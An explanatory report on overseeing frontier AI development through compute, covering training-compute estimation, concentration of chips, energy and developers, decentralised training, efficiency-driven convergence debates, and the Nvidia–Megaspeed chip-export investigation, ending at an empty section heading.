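# Oversight of frontier AI development when computing power is widely distributed

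## What does it mean for compute to be spread widely while model development is not?

Oversight of frontier AI development is the effort by governments and other outside bodies to know what the builders of the most capable AI models are doing, and to constrain it where it is dangerous. A frontier developer is an organisation that builds models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Overseers can approach a developer directly, through inspections or legal duties, or indirectly, through the computing hardware it depends on. The indirect route has drawn much attention. The United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out further options, including an international chip registry and mandatory reports from companies that rent out computing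 power. Such measures depend on who holds the chips, which can change.

A frontier AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a network that turns an input, such as a question, into an output. Training sets those numbers. The developer feeds the network text cut into short pieces called tokens, compares its prediction of each next token with the real one, and adjusts the parameters so that later predictions are slightly better. After trillions of tokens, the developer stops adjusting the parameters, and anyone with a copy of the model can run it, a process called inference.

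Training a frontier model uses tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Running one copy of the finished model may need only a few dozen, but there can be many copies, and they run for as long as people use them. Sastry and colleagues noted that by 2024 most AI computing power already went into running models.

This distinction gives two layers, hardware and models. The hardware layer consists of chips, data centres, networks and the energy that powers them, along with the firms that make, own or rent out this infrastructure. The model layer consists of the design, training, testing and internal use of models, and the organisations that do this work. The hardware layer supplies the model layer with compute, the computing power used to train and run models. Compute is one of three technical inputs to a model, along with data and algorithms, and all three require skilled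 people.

### Counting a training run

The unit of compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. For language models the standard estimate of a training run is:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six has a simple origin, which *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, lays out in an appendix. Each token costs one multiplication and one addition per parameter on its way forward through the network, which makes two. Working out how to adjust the parameters then costs about twice as much again, which makes four more. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) had reached the same figure a few months earlier. The estimate leaves out attention, the part of the network that relates tokens to one another. For the models in the GPT-3 paper that was usually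 less than a tenth of the total.

Take a recent case. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes a model called V4-Pro with 1.6 trillion parameters, trained on 33 trillion tokens. It is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning that each token passes through only some of the network, in this case 49 billion parameters. For such models N is the active number, as *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, specifies in its own table of estimates. So:

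6 × (49 × 10⁹) × (33 × 10¹²) ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Using all 1.6 trillion parameters in the calculation would give about 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than thirty times too much. An error of that size matters when a law imposes duties based on the number of FLOP used in training. The correct figure is still incomplete because it covers only the main phase of training, after which DeepSeek trained a set of specialist models and merged their skills into one model.

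There is a second way to count, from the hardware. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) let developers choose either method. In the hardware version one multiplies the number of chips by the seconds of use, the peak speed of each chip and the fraction of that speed actually achieved. One of the examples the European Commission works through is a model that took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H100, a chip with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second. If the developer achieved half of the peak, the run comes to about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. On the same assumptions the count for V4-Pro would need about 5.4 million chip-hours, or 10,000 H100s for a little over three weeks. (DeepSeek need not have used that chip. The conversion only gives a sense of scale.)

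The two methods should agree, which is useful to an overseer because each relies on information held by a different party. The owner of a data centre knows how many chips were used and for how long, but may know nothing about the model. The developer knows the number of parameters and training tokens, wherever the chips are. When one developer uses one known data centre, an inspector can check either account against the other. But if the hardware has hundreds of owners, the inspector must first collect hundreds of partial records or else rely on the developer's account alone.

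### Why compute became a lever

Sastry and colleagues gave four reasons why compute is easier to govern than anything else that goes into a model. It is detectable, because a cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts and fills a building that needs permits, cooling and a grid connection. It is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, whereas a published algorithm is permanently open to everyone. It is quantifiable, because chips can be counted and have known speeds. Its supply chain is also concentrated. In 2024, TSMC in Taiwan made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML produced, and Nvidia held over 90 percent of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips. Sastry and colleagues rated compute high on all four properties, and a finished model low on detectability and quantifiability,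 medium on excludability, and high on concentration, because so few organisations can make one at the frontier.

That last rating means that in 2024 few organisations made or owned the hardware for frontier models and few developed the models, and that compute governance was built around the concentration of hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of proposed controls, finds that most are designed on the assumption that training happens in large, identifiable data centres. Sastry and colleagues had themselves warned in a footnote that training might be harder to detect if it were spread over many sites or weaker chips.

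### Four things called "distributed compute"

"Distributed compute" can mean at least four things, which makes it hard to discuss whether the hardware is spreading. It can mean chips in many places, chips with many owners, chips that many people can rent, or one training run carried out by many parties. These often occur together, but none requires the others.

Suppose a company owns data centres in six regions, rents none of them out and trains only its own models there. Its chips are in many places, but one company still owns and uses them all. If fifty firms instead kept their machines in a single building, with each using only its own and no renting or joint projects, the compute would have many owners but one location. The graphics cards in private homes and university departments are an extreme case of many owners. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes them as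 an enormous pool of compute that ordinary training methods cannot use, because the cards are of mixed types, belong to individuals and are connected only by the internet.

Most developers in 2024 rented their compute, and outside China three providers (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) dominated the market, according to Sastry and colleagues. Thousands of customers could use chips owned by very few companies. Providers can also end a customer's access, so widespread renting can leave their power to exclude developers unchanged.

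Many parties could carry out a training run together even with one site, one owner and no rental market. For example, several universities could train a model on a state-owned supercomputer that takes no paying customers. Volunteer computing is the more familiar form of joint run. At its peak, Folding@home, which simulates proteins on donated machines, pooled some 280,000 graphics chips, but training a model is a very different workload, so that figure can't be applied to it.

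An overseer would want to know which of these is meant, since each causes a different difficulty. Scattered sites are harder to find. If ownership is scattered, the overseer has to persuade or compel more people before a chip is switched off. With open rental, the overseer has to work out who the customers are, and with a shared run, who is responsible for the result.

### Distributed and decentralised training

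The last of these meanings has caused the most confusion, and *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) proposes terms to clear it up. Engineers once used "distributed training" for any run on more than one chip, but every frontier model is now trained that way. The paper reserves the term for training across physically distant pools of compute under one coordinating organisation. It uses "decentralised training" for training on compute that a community provides, with no central coordinator.

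They sort examples into a grid by the number of parties and the number of locations. Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, had one party and one location. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had one party and several data centres, which makes it distributed. INTELLECT-1 is their example of decentralised training, which has many parties in many locations. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes a model of 10 billion parameters trained on up to 112 H100s at a time, supplied by 30 independent providers across three continents. They put only a question mark in the remaining box, for many parties in one location.

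Both kinds of training use the same advances, chiefly methods that let distant machines exchange updates less often, but they could have opposite effects on how concentrated AI development is. A large developer spreads a run over several sites because no single site can supply enough electricity, and Kryś and colleagues expect this to reinforce the lead of the biggest companies. Decentralised projects want to build a counterweight to those companies. News that AI training has become "distributed" could therefore be evidence for more concentration or for less. The terminology is also inconsistent. *Beyond A Single AI Cluster*, a 2025 survey, applies "decentralized" both to Meta's training of Llama 3 on its own clusters and to INTELLECT-1.

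Kryś and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that no training run had yet been fully decentralised, and INTELLECT-1 accepted only approved contributors. Two runs in 2026 were more open. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) let participants join and leave freely while training a model of 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens. However, each participant was expected to bring at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips, and a validator scored the contributions and chose which ones counted in each round. By the formula above, the run used about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, a twentieth of V4-Pro's total. Avraham and colleagues, who work at the company Pluralis Research, trained a smaller model, Pluralis-8B, on 330 contributor nodes that were mostly consumer graphics cards. No contributor held the whole model, but every node had to pass through a single gatekeeping program, and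 Pluralis hosted the services that monitored the run and saved its progress.

These runs don't meet the strict definition of "decentralised training", which allows no central coordinator at all. They better fit a looser definition, in which many independent contributors train one model together and nobody owns all the hardware. The looser definition is the most useful for questions of oversight because it distinguishes ownership of the chips from control of the project. The two were clearly separate in Pluralis-8B, where hundreds of machines did the computation, while researchers at one company had designed the system and published the result.

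### Four combinations

Compute and model development can each be concentrated or dispersed. "Dispersed compute" here means that many parties own the chips or can rent them. Spreading one company's chips across many sites is not enough to make compute dispersed.

| | Few developers | Many developers |
|---|---|---|
| **Concentrated compute** | xAI trains Grok 3 in one location | Start-ups and universities rent from three large compute providers |
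| **Dispersed compute** | One company designs Pluralis-8B and 330 contributor nodes train it | Communities pool their own chips to build models that they own together |

The combination at issue is the one at the lower left, but on a much larger scale than Pluralis-8B. It does not require decentralised training. In this scenario, hundreds of firms in dozens of countries own large data centres, chips are plentiful and energy is cheap, and any mid-sized company could rent enough of both for a very large training run. Yet only five or six organisations can turn that compute into a frontier model. "Few developers" here means few frontier developers, because many developers already make small models. The estimates in *UberWeb* alone cover open models from nine developers, and no model is above 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

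Such a world may not be stable. If scarce compute is what keeps the number of frontier developers small, plentiful compute should increase it, and the lower left would turn into the lower right. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) argues similarly that once training can be split into pieces that fit consumer hardware, networks of small actors can build capable models. These need not be the most capable models, however. Discussing efficiency in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues argue that cheaper computation brings any given level of ability within reach of more people, while the top level stays with a small number of actors for as long as larger runs keep producing better models. Kryś and colleagues add that the largest companies can quickly adopt any method that makes decentralised training work better.

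The reply is convincing where access to compute is broad but unequal, with many able to rent a great deal and a few able to afford far more. It is weaker if compute becomes so abundant that nobody has an advantage in it. Development would then stay concentrated only if something else were scarce, such as data, talent or routes to market, which the BlockTrain paper itself lists among the factors that shape AI production. An overseer would find these harder to work with. Sastry and colleagues rated data, algorithms and talent on the same four properties as compute, and rated none of them high on any.

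## How concentrated are compute, energy and model development today?

In late 2026, few organisations build the most capable AI models, and computing power is not widely distributed either. A handful of companies own most of the chips, and their share has grown.

### Who owns the chips

The most detailed public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research institute that reconstructs chip sales from company accounts, analysts' reports and news of large purchases. It estimates that five companies known as hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google is the largest owner, with about a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?* attributes three quarters of Google's total to chips the company designed itself.

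These shares are based on chips' theoretical peak speed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* converts every fleet into "H100-equivalents" by dividing the peak number of 8-bit operations each chip can perform per second by the same figure for Nvidia's H100. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The estimates leave out chips smuggled into China, and they assign rented chips to the company that rents them out rather than to its customers.

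Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that world AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If that rate held between early 2024 and the end of 2025, the compute outside the five companies grew about sixfold, even as its share fell from 37% to 29%. A mid-sized owner may therefore have several times as many chips as it had in 2024 and still be further behind those companies.

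### What the developers use, and where they get it

Ownership of AI chips is a poor guide to who uses them, because OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they run on. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers were using in December 2025 for research, training and inference combined.

| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Main source |
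|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Rents from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Parent company |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Rents from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Parent company, plus some rented |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Mostly its own data centres |

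The ranges for Google and Meta are wide because neither company discloses how it divides its chips between frontier models and other uses. The estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic depend partly on what is counted when a cloud company runs their models for its own customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* warns that this choice could change those two estimates by 10 to 25%.

The medians add up to about 6.1 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's working stock was about 16 million at the time, assuming chips take three months to install, so the five developers used about 38% of it. If installation takes six months, the stock falls to 12 million and their share rises to about half. The rest went to smaller developers, open-weight models, and systems such as those that choose which advertisements and posts to show on Instagram.

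Under the three-month assumption, about ten million H100-equivalents were outside frontier developers' control. Epoch estimates that one million is enough to run dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once. The world therefore already had enough chips for more frontier developers, but few appeared. This is some evidence, though not strong, that chip supply alone doesn't determine how many frontier developers there are, since a start-up can't rent machines that Meta needs for its own business.

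Computing power for rent has also become scarcer. Epoch found that the hourly price of an AI chip rose by about 30% between January and May 2026, and named Anthropic and OpenAI as the most likely cause. By then, Anthropic had agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre built by its competitor xAI, as part of a deal worth up to $15 billion a year. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports its total purchase and lease obligations, which are mostly for computing. Anthropic also plans to have its own data centres, which Forlini (2026) describes in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, using the company's stock-market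 filing. Such commitments are a better guide to a developer's ambitions than to its capacity. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* distinguishes capacity under contract from capacity that has power, permits and a connection.

If the two biggest renters of compute keep outgrowing the market, little will be left for anyone else. In a deliberately simple illustration from Epoch, they start with 20% of world compute and grow a third faster than the total, so their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. Epoch doubts that such growth can last, because it would soon depend on a far larger chip industry.

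### Countries and power

Compute is even more concentrated by location. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* for November that about 72% of the compute produced since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. All other countries together have less than a fifth, and part of that belongs to American companies with data centres abroad. The estimate draws on customs records, which suit this purpose because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data, puts the American share at 78% for the first half of 2026 alone.

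China holds about 18% of the world's AI chips by number but only 10% by computing power, since it relies more on weaker chips. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts its share at about 11% when measured by electricity, a figure taken from Epoch's ownership data. The forecast projects that China's share will rise to 15% by 2031, when the United States would have roughly 69%, Europe 5% and all other countries 11%.

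Some power figures cover only the chips, while others cover the whole data centre. All the AI chips sold by January 2026 needed over 10 gigawatts, about twice the consumption of New York City, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Epoch rates chips by their own maximum draw, and a data centre needs roughly double that for cooling, networking and other overheads. OpenAI disclosed 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025, up from 0.2 two years earlier. That is about a tenth of the roughly 20 gigawatts needed worldwide once overheads are included, close to the 10 to 15% share that Epoch calculates from chips. Using the 10-gigawatt chip figure instead would overstate OpenAI's share as a fifth.

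A country with abundant cheap electricity but no chips has no share of AI power, so broad access to energy would disperse compute only if chips and capital followed it. The June issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected that the hyperscalers would spend $770 billion on capital investment in 2026. If the trends in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) continue, the leading AI supercomputer in 2030 will need $200 billion of hardware and 9 gigawatts of power. The same paper found that companies' share of AI supercomputing had risen while the share held by governments and universities had fallen.

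Compute seems to be less concentrated by site than by owner. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that just over 60 very large data centres, finished or under construction, represent about 27% of deployed compute, and that three of them are in China. But this counts only the sites that Epoch has been able to track, so the other 73% may include large sites that it has missed.

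### How many developers are at the frontier?

Between four and six developers are at the frontier of AI, depending on the criterion. Epoch's list of five is based on compute, and Epoch cautions that the developers with the most chips don't necessarily have the best models. In its review of 2025, Interconnects, a newsletter on open-weight models, counted four substantive providers of closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's service or a partner's.

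Training compute appears similarly concentrated. Our World in Data reported in December 2026 that the seven largest training runs in Epoch's database all came from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google. The largest, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, used an estimated 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, almost a hundred times the figure for the main training phase of DeepSeek's V4-Pro. However, about half of the notable models in the database have no estimate, including many of the newest. Anthropic has no model in the top seven, yet in November 2026 its Claude Fable 5.2 set the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Fable scored 174, beating the previous record of 169, held by GPT-6 Astra.

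Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* uses the same database to show that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated training compute for frontier models. Dan Wang's November 2026 essay for Freedom Frequency, *America and China*, puts the leading American developers six to nine months ahead of the leading Chinese ones.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

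An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight model in the first months of 2026 scored, on average, about what the best closed model had scored four months earlier. The gap was 8 points on its capabilities index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's earlier estimate was a lag of three months and a gap of 7 points.

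The lag is longer on other tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months where the questions are public, but eight to ten where they are private. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private results are probably the better guide to general ability. On this evidence, the lag was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model. It had been shrinking before then. According to SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, open models did not match GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI released in early 2023, until July 2024, while DeepSeek matched GPT-4o within about seven months.

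All these estimates compare released models. *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) describes a research system that used an unreleased Anthropic model to prove a quantum computing conjecture open since 2008. The lag behind the best existing model is longer by the number of months its developer keeps it unreleased.

The lag also shows what anyone can download rather than what anyone could train. Specialised companies with large budgets develop the best open-weight models. A hospital that runs one of these models gains most of a frontier model's capability, but it does not become a developer for the purposes of this report.

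### Why renting chips would not be enough

Even if hundreds of firms could each rent the compute for one frontier training run, they would still lack the compute for the experiments that precede it. Developers test designs and data mixtures on many smaller runs before committing to a large one. Epoch estimates that research and experiments took most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, well ahead of final training runs, and sees the same pattern at other developers.

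Developing a frontier model also takes know-how. Much of what developers learn from experiments stays unpublished, and the people who have that knowledge are few and expensive. Epoch reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, offered leading researchers enormous pay packages in 2025. Wang argues that researchers from China move to American laboratories for the compute and the colleagues as well as the salaries. But secrets leak or are rediscovered, and other developers' lag of months behind the leaders suggests that many stay secret only briefly.

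Customers supply two further advantages, training data and revenue. Their reactions to a model's answers are data that an outsider can't buy, and Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) singles out learning from user feedback as a way for closed developers to pull ahead. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026, and income on that scale funds the compute for the next model, which attracts more customers.

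The last and newest advantage is that a developer can use its best model for AI research before anyone outside has access to it. Linford reports that evaluators think Anthropic's pace has doubled, and Fable 5.2 did score above the earlier trend. Bogaart and colleagues seem right to call that score a single data point, and a fast quarter could have several causes.

Some of these obstacles would disappear if compute became abundant. Because compute is scarce, leading developers can run more experiments than their rivals and attract researchers who want chips. Those two advantages would fade if every rival had as much compute as it could use. Unpublished methods, user data and early use of unreleased models would remain advantages. The public evidence is better on the advantages that would fade than on those that would remain, which makes forecasting harder.

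### Cheaper training widens access and raises the frontier

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) argue in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that cheaper computation spreads AI capabilities without displacing the leading developers. They define compute efficiency as the performance a developer gets for each dollar of training compute. It rises when chips of a given speed become cheaper and when better algorithms reach the same result with fewer operations. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021.

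Rising efficiency lowers the cost of a given level of performance each year (the *access effect*). It also increases the performance that a given budget buys each year (the *performance effect*), which benefits the leader too.

Say that efficiency triples every year and that a leader spends $1 billion on a training run today. After t years the same result costs:

$1 billion ÷ 3ᵗ

If the cost of achieving a given result falls to a third each year, a result that costs $1 billion today will cost $333 million after one year and about $111 million after two. A firm with $111 million to spend can then match what the leader did two years before. But if the leader still spends $1 billion, it gets nine times as much effective compute (compute adjusted for the gain in efficiency) as it did at the start, so it remains nine times ahead of the smaller firm. A university department with $1 million would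 wait a little over six years to match today's result.

The example uses three simplifying assumptions from the paper: budgets stay constant, everyone shares the same efficiency gains, and each developer has only the models it trains itself. In practice, leaders have raised their budgets faster than others and kept some improvements private, which widens the gap. Open-weight models narrow it, because people can use them without training their own. In an experiment that Bogaart and colleagues describe, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Such attacks had previously required considerable expertise or special access to frontier models.

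Pilz and colleagues also allow for performance ceilings. Once a program reads handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy, a better one is hardly more useful, and the followers catch up. When a program's value depends on beating an opponent, as in share trading or a lawsuit, even a slight lead can remain very valuable.

### The case for convergence

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* treats something like a ceiling as the normal case. In this paper Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue that the returns to compute diminish so steeply that developers with small budgets will approach the leaders. They start from a published scaling law:

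L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

L is the loss, a measure of a model's error in predicting the next token, and C is training compute in FLOP. No amount of compute brings the loss below 1.7. Each halving of the part above 1.7 takes about 88 times as much compute.

They then compare two developers that both begin with $1,000, enough for about 10²⁰ FLOP. Each year, better hardware provides both with 1.4 times as much compute per dollar, and better algorithms make that compute 2.8 times as effective. The "meek" developer never raises its budget, while the leader multiplies its budget by about 3.6 every year. Under these assumptions, the leader's advantage in loss peaks at about 0.20 after a little more than three years. After ten years, the leader is spending over $300 million, more than 300,000 times as much as the meek developer, and its advantage has shrunk to about 0.09.

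Both accounts are consistent with this arithmetic, but they differ on how much a small difference in loss matters. Gundlach and colleagues fit a curve from loss to scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and find the same rise and fall in the leader's advantage. They also find that the advantage lasts longer on tasks that require several correct answers in a row, because the success rates for each step multiply. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 20-step task about 82% of the time, while one at 95% completes it about 36% of the time. Much of the demand in 2026 is for agents that carry out long tasks of this kind, which puts developers with less compute at a disadvantage.

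The assumption of a fixed target is more vulnerable. The scaling law describes imitation of a fixed body of human text. Gundlach and colleagues say they are unsure whether their model holds when developers train AI systems on AI-generated data or by reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and reward. They make a similar exception for contests between adversaries. They also cite a projection that progress in reasoning models would slow, but the Epoch index has risen faster since developers introduced such models in late 2024.

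Their own data are mixed. Among models that cost between 50 cents and a dollar per million tokens to run, the best came very close to the best at any price. This supports convergence in what people can afford to use, but the same few developers could be selling both the cheap and the expensive models. For training, they had to use the number of parameters as a stand-in for compute, and the gap appeared to be constant or growing, a result they call inconclusive.

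Comparing the United States and China gives a rough check on both accounts. According to Wang, the United States has about seven times as much compute as China. If efficiency grows 3.9-fold a year, as the figures of Gundlach and colleagues imply, a developer with a seventh of the leader's compute should need about 17 months to match it. Wang reports a lag of no more than half that. Chinese developers may be catching up faster than their compute alone would allow by learning from the leaders, or national totals may be a poor guide to how much compute any one developer can use for a model.

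Evidence would favour Pilz and colleagues if the leading developers kept a steady lead on long tasks and private tests, and customers still paid extra for the newest model. The rise in Epoch's estimate of the open-weight lag from three months to four is only weak support for their view, since the two averages cover different periods. Converging scores on a test with a ceiling should count for little on either side, because every gap eventually closes on such a test. The strongest support for Gundlach and colleagues would be a developer that trains its own models on a small, flat budget, without copying from a stronger one, and gets closer to the frontier every year while the leaders' spending multiplies.

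## How does control over models differ from control over chips?

Some companies, such as Google, own the compute on which they develop their models. Others rent it, as Anthropic does from Amazon, in which case the compute owner and the model developer each have powers that the other lacks. These powers differ mostly because a chip is a physical object and a trained model is data.

### Chips are objects and models are information

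| | AI chip | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Needs a chip factory | Takes minutes on a fast connection |
| Sharing | Work for one user displaces work for another | Any number of people can each hold a copy |
| Moving | By lorry or plane, through customs | Over a network |
| Altering | Its design is fixed at manufacture | Further training can change its behaviour |
| Measuring | Has a known peak speed | Needs tests, which may miss abilities |
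| Taking back | Possible, if someone can find it | Nobody can be sure of finding every copy |

At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, takes up 1.6 terabytes. It fits on a portable drive and can be copied over a 10-gigabit connection in a little over 20 minutes. A cluster of 10,000 H100s could train such a model in about three weeks, but it would draw about 12 megawatts, and a second set of chips would have to be manufactured.

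A copied model still needs chips to run, however. Someone who steals the parameters and owns fifty chips can run perhaps one copy, while the developer may be running thousands. Controlling hardware therefore limits how widely a thief can use a stolen model, but it cannot recover the model.

It is also impossible to tell what a model can do from the amount of compute used to train it. Heim and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes at a superhuman level but took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, about a hundredth of the figure for models like GPT-4. Even the developer has to test a new model to find out what it can do, and outsiders can test only what the developer lets them use.

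### What each owner can decide

A chip maker or compute provider controls who gets computing power. It can refuse a customer, cut off an existing one, set the price and choose who gets the newest machines first. But it knows little about what customers do with them. According to Heim and colleagues, a data-centre operator can see how many chips a customer uses, of what type and when, and how much internet traffic passes through. That is often enough to tell training from inference, since a cluster that answers users' requests needs constant traffic, while one that trains a model mostly reads data stored on site. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, although nobody had systematically tested them on customers who disguise their work. Even a provider that detects training may still know little about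 the model being trained.

The developer picks the model's training data and the behaviour to reward, writes the terms of use and decides who gets access. It may keep its best model for its own staff. It can also retrain a model to change its behaviour, using the same chips.

Some proposals would give more power to those who control the hardware. Heim and colleagues describe a "start switch" for risky training runs, which they present as speculative. Cryptographic keys would be divided among several parties, and no run could begin until enough of them agreed. Nuclear weapons have similar locks. Even if the switch worked, the key-holders could decide only whether a run goes ahead, not what the model learns.

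### One provider or twenty

Suppose a developer rents all its compute from one provider. If that provider ends the contract, the developer has no compute until it finds another. If the developer instead rents equally from twenty providers, losing one removes only 5% of its compute, so a single provider gains little leverage by threatening to leave.

Dispersal also reduces what each provider can know. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, divided equally, would appear to each of the twenty providers as a job of 5 × 10²⁴. Splitting one run that finely is technically difficult, but a developer can more easily put its main run with one provider, its experiments with several others and its customers' requests with the rest. Then no provider sees the whole programme. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that each provider's billing records cover only its own business, and that a customer refused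 by one provider can split its work among others or take it to another country.

The leading AI developers of 2026 rely on only a few providers of computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic each depend on two or three main providers, and the market has little spare capacity, so a provider that withdrew could do real damage. It is much less clear that a provider would withdraw to protect the public. It earns money from the developer, and if that developer uses most of its capacity, the two depend on each other equally. Google and xAI also compete with Anthropic while renting machines to it, which gives them a motive to exploit its dependence whether or not its models are dangerous. A single provider is therefore a strong but unreliable check on a developer, because its reasons for acting have little to do with safety.

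A government can make the check more reliable by ordering providers to act. It can give the same order on the same day to twenty providers under its legal system, so it keeps most of its power even when no single provider has any, but if the providers are in twenty different countries, all twenty governments have to agree.

Dispersing computing power also has a benefit, because it limits the power of the companies that rent it out. If every developer rented from the same company, that company could decide which of them survived. With twenty companies, a developer refused by one can go to another, whether the reasons for the refusal were good or bad.

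### Nvidia and Megaspeed

In late 2026, Congress was investigating how well a chip maker can control where its products end up. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power for training AI models, was one of Nvidia's biggest customers, according to Faisal's *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal* (2026). American officials have been investigating since 2024 whether it helped Chinese customers obtain chips that US export rules deny them. On 23 November 2026, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other entities in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to its Entity List, so American firms need a licence to supply them. In its filing, quoted in *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026), the department cited a "significant risk" that these firms are, or will become, involved in diverting chips. Megaspeed denies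 wrongdoing.

Restricted computing power can reach a Chinese developer if someone ships the chips on to China, or if the developer uses them over the internet while they stay in Malaysia. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records Senator Tim Scott raising both possibilities when he opened the hearing on 3 December. An inspector who counts the machines can discover that some have been shipped on, but remote use leaves them all in place, and only the company that rents them out knows who is using them.

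Nvidia and its critics disagree about what the company knew. In a prepared statement for a closed House interview on 1 December, chief executive Jensen Huang said that Nvidia had obeyed the export laws and that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. After eleven hours of questions, Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, said Huang had admitted under oath that some Nvidia chips had reached China. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports both statements. The Republican majority's summary, *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2026), makes the slightly weaker claim that Huang had seen reports of smuggling and did not deny them. Neither Meeks nor the summary says Huang conceded that Megaspeed was responsible.

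Accounts also differ on when Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. A company spokesperson said it was June 2025. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told the House that he ordered the block in October 2025, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026). By the government's timeline, Commerce investigators had asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025, so the company acted either about one month or about five months later. Nvidia also says it never received an "is informed" letter, the formal notice that a company needs a licence to ship to a particular customer. Scott has asked the Commerce Department for a list of all such letters since January 2025.

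Both matters are still open. The Justice Department has taken over a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, and the House committees released the full transcript of Huang's interview on 4 December (*Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview*, 2026).

Even if Nvidia's account is accurate, its control over the chips was weak. A sales block stops future shipments but doesn't affect the chips a customer already has. Teter indicated that Nvidia may not have told the manufacturers who distribute its products in Southeast Asia about the block. He also indicated that in 2025 he might not have taken a failure to locate up to 50 of Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips as a sign of smuggling. Fifty chips are far too few to train a frontier model, but they may be enough to run one.

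Nvidia knew even less about how its chips were used. According to the majority, Huang said he was not familiar with the military uses of Nvidia's technology, including by its own customers, and would defer to the government on them.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

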